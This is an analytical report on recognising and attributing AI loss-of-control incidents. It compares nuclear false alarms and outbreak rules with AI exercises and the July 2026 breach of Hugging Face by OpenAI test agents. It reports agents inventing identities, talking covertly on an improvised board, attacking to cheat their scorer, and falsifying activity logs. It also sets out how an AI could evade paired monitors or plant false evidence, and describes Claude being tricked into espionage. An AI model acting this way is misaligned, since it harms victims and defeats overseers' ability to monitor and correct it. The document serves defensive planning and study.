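The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, set out when a government must alert the rest of the world. A single case of smallpox, or of a new subtype of human influenza, is always enough. For most other events, officials work through a decision instrument with four questions:

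1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of the assessment. The organisation's director-general then decides, with advice from an expert committee, whether to declare an international emergency. Amendments adopted in 2024 kept the questions and added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The director-general can declare one when a disease is at high risk of spreading widely and overwhelming health systems, even if it has not yet done so.

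Experts can disagree about whether a crisis has begun even when they agree on which questions to ask. The World Health Organization's emergency committee on Covid was divided when it met in January 2020, and the director-general declared an emergency a week later.

Missile-warning officers look for two independent kinds of evidence. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, and radars later pick up the missile in flight. US Strategic Command uses this approach, called dual phenomenology, to judge the threat when satellites detect a possible launch, according to the Nautilus Institute. The two kinds of sensor tend to make different mistakes. In 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Satellites that detect rocket heat would not have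 picked up those echoes.

Confirmation takes time, however. During the Cold War, satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning and the main radars about 15. Waiting for the radars to confirm an attack could therefore use up half the time to decide.

### The false alarm of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack. Staff had planned to test new warning software by simulating a world war on an off-line backup system, according to the U.S. Space Force. The simulated missiles instead appeared on the live system and on screens at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The warning was convincing because the simulation was designed to resemble an all-out attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains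 that operators had seen false warnings before, but this one had the unmistakable pattern of such an attack.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, since nobody could explain how the test software had reached the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

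Defense Secretary Harold Brown described how officers caught the error in his memo to President Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed details that did not fit a real attack. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but radars had detected no missiles and satellites had detected no matching launches. Officers held an emergency conference one level below the one that would have included the president, and they concluded that the warning was false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says this took eight minutes from when the test data appeared.

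The officers could make this check because some sensor data reached them without passing through the faulty display. They also knew that the satellites and radars were working, so the lack of detections was evidence against an attack. The matching screens in three command centres were not independent evidence of one, because all three showed the same test data. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* applies this to military staffs that use AI assistants. If one assistant summarises a fictional missile strike and two others build on the summary, an officer may receive three consistent reports of something that never happened.

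The officers took precautions before they were certain. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown gave his account in the same month as the alarm, but he also wanted to reassure the president.

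Brown thought new rules for connecting the test computer had ruled out a repeat. Seven months later, another fault at NORAD put twos in place of zeros in routine messages, and Strategic Air Command's screens showed 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors once more showed nothing unusual, and commanders stood the crews down. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, but NORAD could not make it fail again. GAO, Congress's auditor, later reported that new safeguards should prevent both kinds of error.

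One of these alarms reached the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in a phone call at three in the morning. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. In a colleague's account, Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before calling Carter. A minute before he planned to call Carter, his military assistant told him that other warning systems had detected no launches.

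Agreed signs of an attack can therefore produce serious false alarms, and the safeguards may depend on calm circumstances. According to the Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same errors could have had worse results during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Still, the officers in 1979 knew what other evidence a real attack should produce and where to look for it.

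### Five definitions and a mild case

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs of lost control and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. The same event can also count as loss of control under one definition but not another.

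The UK AI Security Institute's tests provide a mild case. One agent invented identities to try to get malicious code into a real software project. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and that the project's human maintainer refused the code. After staff detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, they stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

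| Source | What counts as loss of control | Does the mild case count? |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No, because staff stopped the agents quickly |
| Apollo Research's playbook | Three degrees, ranked by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt | At most "Deviation", the lowest degree |
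| RAND's report | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences | Arguable, because accepted malicious code could have spread |
| California's SB 53 | A reportable incident includes loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| EU code of practice | A risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Partly, because staff could shut the agents down but had not reliably directed them |

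In the playbook, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research reviewed existing definitions of "loss of control" and found no common one. Other industries were little help, since the term can mean a skidding car or a leak of personal data. Of their three degrees, the middle one, "Bounded" loss of control, covers events that do great damage and are difficult but possible to contain. The top degree, "Strict", covers permanent outcomes such as human extinction. The researchers base the boundary between the lower two on the economic losses that American agencies use to identify a national-level event.

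Some of the disagreement in the table reflects different purposes. SB 53 covers what developers are supposed to report, and the EU code covers which risks they are supposed to assess. Neither was written to help a minister recognise that a crisis had begun. SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. That clause would not apply to the mild case either, because the agent used its false identities to deceive an outside maintainer, not its developer.

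A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, is much broader. It covers a system that acts contrary to its instructions or goes beyond its intended scope. The mild case would probably qualify, and so might a chatbot that ignored a request for a short answer, unless the bill's closing reference to harm to humanity applies to every item on its list.

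Most of these definitions are hard to use at the start of a crisis because they depend on how it ends. Officials can't tell whether regaining control will be extremely costly until they have tried. The Safety Report's definition works well for deciding which past events belong in the most serious category, but officials who used it to detect the start of a crisis would have to wait until much of the damage was done.

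The Eurasia Review article suggests that the first clear sign may be an operation that continues after the responsible person has ordered it to stop. People could observe this while events are still unfolding, without having to show that the system meant to disobey. The article's example is a military logistics system whose main screen confirms that it has stopped redirecting shipments, while another piece of software continues to issue changes.

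A system's failure to stop when ordered may be the nearest thing to a case definition for AI. But ordinary software can also fail to stop, and someone must already be suspicious enough to give the order. The definition would also miss a system that obeyed because it was waiting for a better moment to resist.

The article also separates three findings that call for different responses:

- A system has exceeded its authority, which is a boundary violation.
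- People could not contain it in time, which is a failure of control.
- The evidence is missing or unreliable, so nobody can verify control.

The third is easy to ignore, because an organisation that can't prove anything is wrong may carry on as usual. The article recommends reducing the system's permissions in proportion to the uncertainty, without declaring the system out of control.

### Twelve traces and no confirmed case

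Investigators might do better with many weak signs than with one agreed signature. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, asked whether outsiders could detect a loss of control from public or partly public information. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and open-source investigation, and compiled 12 observable traces. They rated each trace for feasibility, which is how reliably an analyst could detect it, and for how much it would reveal. Six of the twelve show the range:

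| Trace | Feasibility | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of disobedient or manipulative AI behaviour | High | High |
| Far more work than the task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial aim | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run leading models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other machines | Low, or high with regulatory access | High |
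| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

Only the first two traces rate highly in both columns. The second came from interviews about how an AI's behaviour might differ from a human attacker's. One interviewee pointed out that human attackers do the minimum because their time and energy are limited. An AI might disguise a whole program where a person might disguise one function. Pace scored poorly because a capable system could imitate office hours, or might work in ordinary steps without intending to deceive.

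A cybersecurity director called monitoring traffic to model providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The reasoning is that a leading model needs at least eight to sixteen specialised chips, so an agent on a small computer must send its harder questions to a large provider. But millions of legitimate programs also send questions to these providers. An agent inside the developer's own data centre might produce no outside traffic, and a system that had stolen its own weights and enough computing power would not need a provider.

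The ratings are informed opinions. Only three experts assessed the behavioural signs, and only four interviews covered the infrastructure traces. Another interviewee, who had worked for years on automatically detecting odd computer activity, said "we never really succeeded at that". In that person's experience, hand-written signatures for known threats worked better. Nobody has been able to write such signatures for a kind of event that has not yet occurred.

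Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that they had no confirmed loss of control on which to test their traces, so they regard the framework as a starting point for research. A smallpox case definition can be published without helping the virus, but an AI could read a published signature and avoid it, so they would restrict the most detailed signatures to practitioners.

Their paper came out on 23 June 2026, just before a summer of incidents that included the attack on Hugging Face. There are now confirmed cases of AI agents acting without permission. On 9 October, according to Eurasia Review, Anthropic described more cases, in which Claude models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data. Several happened in regular use rather than in tests. The company reported minimal real-world impact.

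Researchers can test the traces on these incidents, although none is a confirmed loss of control in the Safety Report's sense. The agent that invented identities to get its code accepted fits the second trace fairly well, since it went to great lengths for a test. But to judge an alarm, researchers also need to know how many incidents went unnoticed and how often the same traces appear when a system is under control, and they can't learn either from the incidents that people noticed.

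The largest collection of transcripts has the same limitation. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined over 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and found 698 credible scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. That is about 0.4 per cent of the transcripts, but it is not an estimate of how often AI systems scheme, because people tend to share conversations that surprise them.

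A slow loss of control may have no clear beginning. Bollinger and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a defence ministry's supply chain and gradually makes decisions its commanders did not intend. All its access is authorised, and its explanations satisfy the people who check them. After six months, nobody can easily override it. Health agencies face a milder version of this problem with seasonal influenza, which is always present somewhere. They compare deaths with the number expected for the time of year and declare an epidemic when the excess passes a threshold. An organisation could similarly record how often staff overrule an AI and investigate a steady fall. However, staff might overrule it less because it had improved.

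### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good alarm is usually wrong when the event it detects is rare. Suppose that one AI deployment in 10,000 is out of control, and that an alarm goes off for 90 per cent of those deployments and for 1 per cent of the others. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. If *b* is the share of deployments out of control, *c* the chance of catching one and *m* the chance of a misfire, then

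share of alarms that are real = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*m*)

Suppose 100 of a million deployments are out of control, and an alarm catches 90 of them but also misfires on 1 per cent of the rest, or 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are then real, about 0.9 per cent. Catching all 100 would raise that share only to 1 per cent. Cutting misfires to one in a thousand would raise it to about 8 per cent.

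A second alarm helps much more if it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first one's. If officials act only when both alarms go off, they catch 81 of the 100 deployments and get about 100 false alarms, so about 45 per cent of these double alarms are real. However, they miss 19 deployments instead of 10. The same reasoning explains the use of both satellites and radar.

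An adaptive adversary can attack each part of the calculation:

| Situation | Real cases caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9 per cent |
| Two independent alarms, both required | 81 | 100 | 45 per cent |
| One alarm, with concealment | 30 | 9,999 | 0.3 per cent |
| Two independent alarms, both required, with concealment | 9 | 100 | 8 per cent |
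| Two alarms, both required, with a tenth of misfires shared | 81 | 1,090 | 7 per cent |

The rows with concealment show what would happen if the AI hid well enough to cut each alarm's chance of catching it from 90 to 30 per cent. Officials who waited for both alarms would miss 91 of the 100 cases. If they acted on either alarm, they would catch 51 but have to deal with nearly 20,000 false alarms.

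In the last row, the AI is not hiding, but a tenth of the first alarm's misfires have a cause that also sets off the second alarm, such as a corrupted log that both read. The share of double alarms that are real falls from 45 to 7 per cent. If all the misfires had a shared cause, the second alarm would add no information, just as the extra screens added none in 1979.

NORAD's shared cause was accidental, but an AI that can write to both logs could create a shared cause deliberately. It could set off both alarms on harmless deployments until the staff stopped paying attention. If officials require two alarms, it could hide by silencing just one. A satellite and a radar are hard to deceive together because one detects heat and the other detects reflected radio waves. Two monitoring programs on the same company's network may work in the same way, so the same method could deceive both.

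People can get some independent evidence from sources the AI can't alter. A cloud company's electricity meter or a bank's payment records might work if the AI has no access to them, as might a phone call to someone who can look at the machine. Such evidence is often crude or slow to obtain, and an AI with good hacking skills may have more access than its operators think.

The chance that an alarm is real depends on the circumstances. Suppose a developer confirms that one copy of a model has escaped, and officials now think that one in 100 deployments of the same model is out of control. A single alarm on one of those deployments then has about a 48 per cent chance of being real, slightly higher than the chance after two independent alarms on an ordinary day. It is reasonable to react more strongly to the same signal during a crisis. It is also dangerous, because a false alarm does the most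 harm during a crisis, as Sagan warned about missile warnings.

### What players should not know

People who join an AI crisis exercise already know that there will be a crisis, so to them an alarm is almost certainly real, however much doubt the briefers express. To let players practise judging whether a crisis has begun, organisers need to include some sessions in which no system is out of control. They could choose these sessions at random and tell players only that both kinds exist.

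If each alarm had a realistic 0.9 per cent chance of being real, an afternoon session with 20 alarms would include a real one only about one time in six. Organisers will therefore have to make real alarms more common and explain this in the debrief, or players may come to trust alarms too much. They can also send occasional test alarms over several months to the technical staff who would see the first signs, which would suit the subject better than having a minister spend an afternoon on a software bug.

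During play, the white cell should hold back three facts until someone asks for them:

- where each report came from, and whether two reports share a source
- whether the monitors are working
- whether the AI could have altered the records

The answers should take time to arrive within the game, and some should remain uncertain. Red could be allowed to silence one monitor or set off a false alarm elsewhere. Blue would then have to find evidence that Red could not tamper with, much as the officers in 1979 checked the satellites and radars.

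Before the first inject, each team should write down what observation would make it declare a crisis, and what it would do if the evidence were only suggestive. The officers in 1979 had intermediate steps available, from convening a lower-level conference to sending up fighters. AI players could reduce a system's permissions or save its logs before deciding on a national shutdown. In the debrief, organizers can compare these plans with what the teams did. They should count unnecessary shutdowns as well as missed escapes, because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by shutting everything down at the first alarm.

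Eurasia Review's article on simulated war recommends testing military AI systems by removing an exercise label, inserting contradictory reports or replaying an old briefing. Each would also be a good way to rehearse recognising the start of a crisis. But an unlabelled report could reach people outside the exercise and cause a false alarm like NORAD's. The control team therefore needs a complete record of what is fictional, a way to stop the exercise immediately, and a contact in every real operations centre that might receive a stray message.

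## Finding out that an AI was responsible

The officers who checked the false alarm of 1979 had to find out whether missiles were coming, but not whose they were. In a crisis that an AI system may have caused, officials can know that an attack has happened without knowing who or what carried it out. Finding this out, which is called attribution, can be slow in any field. The older exercises could often give it little attention because the players' first decisions seldom depended on it.

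Players in a nuclear wargame usually know from the start who the attacker is. In Proud Prophet, NATO needed four days to trace the biological agent in Bonn, but then the Warsaw Pact invaded and removed any doubt. Planners also worry about harder cases, such as terrorists smuggling a nuclear bomb into a city, but a game between two superpowers leaves those out.

With a disease, attribution can take years without delaying treatment. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI did not publicly name its suspect, an army scientist, until 2008, but doctors could prescribe antibiotics without knowing who he was. Dark Winter's players needed to know the attacker only when they considered striking back. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe a newer set of pandemic exercises, which they ran ten times with 119 participants.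 The scenario began with the accidental release of a virus that an AI model had generated, but a vaccine would work equally well if the release had been deliberate. A laboratory can also tell from a sample whether a strain resists a drug, without knowing who made it.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The first response to a cyberattack can depend on who the attacker is. Another *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a tabletop exercise that RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

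| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The first turn opened with a huge cyberattack on software-controlled machines, including driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and a fictional intelligence assessment reported similar attacks around the world. The organisers did not say who was responsible. Players had to discuss who might have done it, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

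In the second turn, a week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their motives.

In all four runs, players argued in the first turn about who was responsible, because their preferred response depended on the answer:

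| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Welcome member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread further | Necessary partner |

The players considered these responses incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help in closing down networks. The players were also uncomfortable waiting for certainty. They said that if they did not know whether more attacks were coming, they would lean towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if that was disruptive too.

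The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses, but "cause-neutral" is a better name, since a government might well regret isolating a data centre that a hospital depended on. In every run the players questioned whether the government could shut down the affected kinds of machines on a large scale, and they had no detailed list of which infrastructure to unplug first.

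After learning in the second turn that an AI was responsible, the players wanted to attack it. They brainstormed options from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but were unsure what would work. They also wanted to better understand the AI's motivations and psychology, partly so that they could communicate with it. In all four runs, they said that they would need to cooperate with China and would have liked a back channel for this before the crisis. Players in two runs disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment the country needed.

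The exercise is good evidence that a group of informed people can find attribution decisive, but weak evidence of how often real officials would. Only 17 of the 50 players counted as current or former government officials, and nine of the 12 people in the third run were junior analysts. The data are observers' notes, from which RAND analysts picked out the judgements that seemed to matter most. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario between runs. They had withheld the attacker's identity and asked the players about it, so it is unsurprising that attribution came up every time.

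A more serious limitation is that the AI was scripted and could not respond to the players' first decisions. The briefing in the second turn also removed all doubt about the cause, so nobody had to decide whether to call Beijing when the experts thought it 60 per cent likely that an AI was responsible.

Attribution can also be slow when the adversary is a state. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare" covers seven later games in which China exploited American anger about AI and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to identify the attacker in time for that to be useful. Much of the difficulty in Robot Insurgency is therefore common to covert attacks in general. An AI adversary adds a suspect that may have acted without orders from any government, and containing it may require help from the country that would otherwise be the main suspect.

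### Nine days in July 2026

A real case soon tested part of the scenario. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI has published a timeline in its technical report on the incident:

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
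| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

Hugging Face recognised fairly quickly that an AI was involved. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker carried out many thousands of actions through a swarm of short-lived computing environments. The company used its own AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and separate real damage from decoy activity in hours instead of the usual days. But it did not know which model the attacker had used, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards removed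 or a freely available one. When Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the disclosure on 20 July, readers still could not tell whether a government, a criminal or nobody had given the agents their orders.

The two companies solved the problem by comparing evidence. OpenAI had found Hugging Face passwords and access tokens among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. This was how OpenAI learned that the two investigations concerned the same incident, as Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server. Without OpenAI's records, that name might equally have meant that the attacker had broken into OpenAI as well.

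OpenAI was the organisation best placed to identify the culprit and had held relevant evidence for weeks, but it did not yet know that it was involved. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert had linked suspicious internal activity to the same kind of test and decided that they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs that the company failed to act on.

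### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company and reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

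Explanations of the models' motive changed as investigators saw more evidence. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. A week later, a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the program that scored their test. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They had worked out how to produce the expected answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

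The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some agents assigned work to others, which could easily mislead an investigator. A single agent's record might show it following detailed instructions, as if it had a human commander, when the instructions had come from another copy of the same model.

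METR could learn this much because OpenAI had recorded the agents' reasoning. The players in Robot Insurgency had no such records, and neither did Hugging Face. METR still had limited time and depended on the data OpenAI supplied. It also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. An exercise should therefore not assume that officials will learn why an AI attacked as soon as they learn which company owns it.

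### An AI with people giving the orders

Someone may have ordered an attack even if an AI acted autonomously during it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

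Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. They had tricked Claude into helping by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing defences. At its peak, the operation made several requests per second, too many for a person to type.

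| | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hugging Face attack, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target | People | The agents |
| People's role during the attack | Approved the important steps | None; OpenAI staff had set the test |
| Who could trace the source | Anthropic, which ran the model | OpenAI, after comparing evidence with Hugging Face |
| How the developer stopped its model's part | Banned the group's accounts | Stopped the tests |

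A victim might have found the two attacks hard to tell apart, because in both, software worked faster than any person could and chose many of its own steps. The attacks differed in a few human decisions, which showed most clearly in the developer's records. Anthropic's report does not give the evidence for linking the group to the Chinese state, so outsiders have to take that link largely on trust.

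These cases suggest that a government investigating a suspected rogue AI should ask every major developer to search its records, including developers that believe they are victims or bystanders. In an exercise, someone with access to those records needs to be present or reachable by phone. But this method only works if the AI runs on a developer's computers or buys access from a developer. A copy on stolen machines might leave no such records, and a developer might delay admitting something that would expose it to lawsuits or sanctions.

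Governments would also have to decide how to treat an attack that a foreign company's AI carried out without orders. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Chinese officials would have had to judge whether it was an attack by the United States, carelessness by an American company, or both. The categories in the RAND exercise overlap in such a case, because an AI can be out of control and still have an owner in a rival state.

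### When someone plants the evidence

Human attackers already plant false evidence. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea put code in their malware that pointed to North Korea. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Attribution specialists therefore expect deception, so an AI that plants evidence would not be an entirely new problem for them.

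An AI adversary might have unusually good access to the evidence of its own actions. During the Hugging Face incident, agents learned to make their activity records show one command when they had run another. METR found such falsification in about 7 per cent of the records it examined. All the cases it noticed were small tests, and the agents seem to have been trying to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators. METR looked for more ambitious falsification and found none, but acknowledged that a successful enough attempt might leave no trace. Nobody has reported that the agents tried to frame another company or country.

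An AI that can plan could have a strong reason to fake evidence of a Chinese attack. If the players in Robot Insurgency were right, the United States and China would need to cooperate to contain the AI, and the false evidence could prevent that. If China attacked, it would have a reason to make the attack look like the work of a rogue AI, because the United States might then invite it to cooperate instead of responding with military force. When each suspect has a reason to imitate the other, evidence against either is less reliable.

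An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are only two possible attackers, China and a rogue AI, and the players can confront China or cooperate with it. The expected harm is:

| | China attacked | A rogue AI attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Players confront China | 20 | 100 |
| Players cooperate with China | 80 | 10 |

If *c* is the probability that China was responsible, the expected loss is 100 − 80*c* from confronting it and 10 + 70*c* from cooperating. Confrontation is better only if *c* is above 0.6.

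Suppose the players initially consider the two attackers equally likely. Investigators then find traces that appear in 80 per cent of Chinese attacks and, by coincidence, in 10 per cent of attacks by a rogue AI. The result depends on how often a rogue AI would plant such traces when they did not appear by chance:

| How often the AI plants traces | Probability that China attacked | Better choice |
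|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.89 | Confront |
| Half the time | 0.59 | Cooperate, narrowly |
| Always | 0.44 | Cooperate |

In the bottom row, finding the traces makes China slightly less likely to be responsible than before, because a rogue AI would always leave them and China sometimes would not. Players who took the traces at face value would expect a loss of 29 from confrontation, when the true expected loss was 64. But nobody has data on how often an AI would plant evidence. A government that assumed every trace was false could also reject a correct conclusion, and a guilty state would encourage it to.

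Investigators can look for evidence that the attacker would have found hard to forge. The genetic fingerprint in Dark Winter's letters was one example, because someone without access to the strain could not easily have supplied it. The matching credentials in July 2026 were persuasive because two companies had found them separately. However, the agents had been inside both companies' systems, so the match would have been weaker evidence if the agents had wanted to mislead anyone.

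### Acting before anyone knows the cause

Hugging Face's response is the best argument for measures that don't depend on knowing the cause. Before it knew whose agents had attacked, the company had closed the weaknesses they first used, rebuilt the affected computers and replaced the stolen credentials. It also reported the incident to law enforcement. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that an AI's involvement doesn't change the fix, which is familiar precautions such as limiting what each account can do. That seems right for a company protecting its own network.

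But these measures did not affect the source of the activity. Hugging Face had shut the agents out by the end of 13 July, yet on 19 July OpenAI's agents were still gaining access to more of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could take two steps that Hugging Face could not. It could stop the tests once it had identified them as the source, and it could halt all use and training of the research model, which it did on 25 July.

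OpenAI had already seen how a repair can fail when the people making it do not understand the cause. On 5 July it took a compromised internal system offline, and that day and the next it blocked the weaknesses it had found. According to its report, its incident response leaders did not realise at the time how significant the agents' communication was. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to exchange messages.

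Cause-neutral responses therefore only postpone the need for attribution, but the delay can be valuable. In the invented example, players who consider the two attackers equally likely do best to cooperate with China, with an expected loss of 45. Knowing the attacker for certain before choosing would reduce the expected loss by 30, to 15. If each day of waiting adds a loss of 10, they should wait less than three days for that knowledge. If strengthening defences and isolating data centres cuts the daily loss to 3, they could wait almost ten days, which is long enough for the week in RAND's scenario or the nine days between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery.

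Planted evidence reduces how long the players should wait for an investigation. If the investigation will name the wrong attacker one time in five, its answer is worth only 15. Even with the defensive measures, the players should then wait no more than five days, because a longer wait, such as a week, would do more harm than the answer is worth.

Some seemingly neutral measures affect the investigation or the suspects. Wiping a computer removes the attacker but may destroy the records that would identify it, so players should save copies first. Isolating a data centre abroad requires help from a government that may be a suspect. That government might also mistake a sudden effort to secure American military communications for preparation for war. Players can reduce this risk by announcing the measure and explaining that they would take it whoever was responsible.

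An exercise could test all this by changing the second turn of Robot Insurgency, in which the organisers announce the cause. They would instead give the players a provisional judgement, the supporting evidence and a list of who could have tampered with that evidence. The players would choose which measures to continue, which developers to question and what to tell Beijing. In some sessions the judgement would be wrong, and players would find out only after acting on it. They would then have to repair relations with a wrongly accused country while the AI was still spreading, or explain to allies why they had shared their defensive plans with the attacker.

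## Response times that cannot be fixed in advance

The estimate of how long players should wait before confronting China assumed they knew how much harm each day of delay would do. Players in a nuclear or pandemic exercise can often estimate this roughly, because a missile's flight or the course of an infection takes a predictable time, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI system.

### Where the older clocks come from

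A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. An attacker can't shorten these times much. Detecting the launch, conferring and sending orders take up part of that time, so the president may have less than ten minutes to decide. Exercise organisers can write that figure into a scenario without knowing what the attacker wants.

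Missile flight time sets the pace of only the end of a nuclear crisis, though. Soviet leaders could have waited for weeks before launching anything, and most of the war in Proud Prophet unfolded no faster than armies could move. Nuclear games therefore already include an opponent who chooses when to strike, but even the fastest missile attack takes a minimum time, and both teams know roughly what it is.

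In an outbreak, the incubation period determines how long the first infections stay hidden, and the generation time determines how soon the next ones follow. The generation time is about three days for influenza and was 17 days in Dark Winter's projection for smallpox. Neither disease spreads faster in response to officials meeting. Dark Winter's council met at intervals of six and seven days, less than half a generation, so it could reconsider its vaccination policy before a full new round of infections.

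An AI system could work at very different speeds. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) reports that Claude often made several requests per second at the peak of the 2025 espionage campaign, and that Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* reports a security consultant's claim that AI agents broke into a company, stole data and encrypted its files within 14 minutes, and that staff noticed nothing for about four and a half hours. Nobody has independently verified his account.

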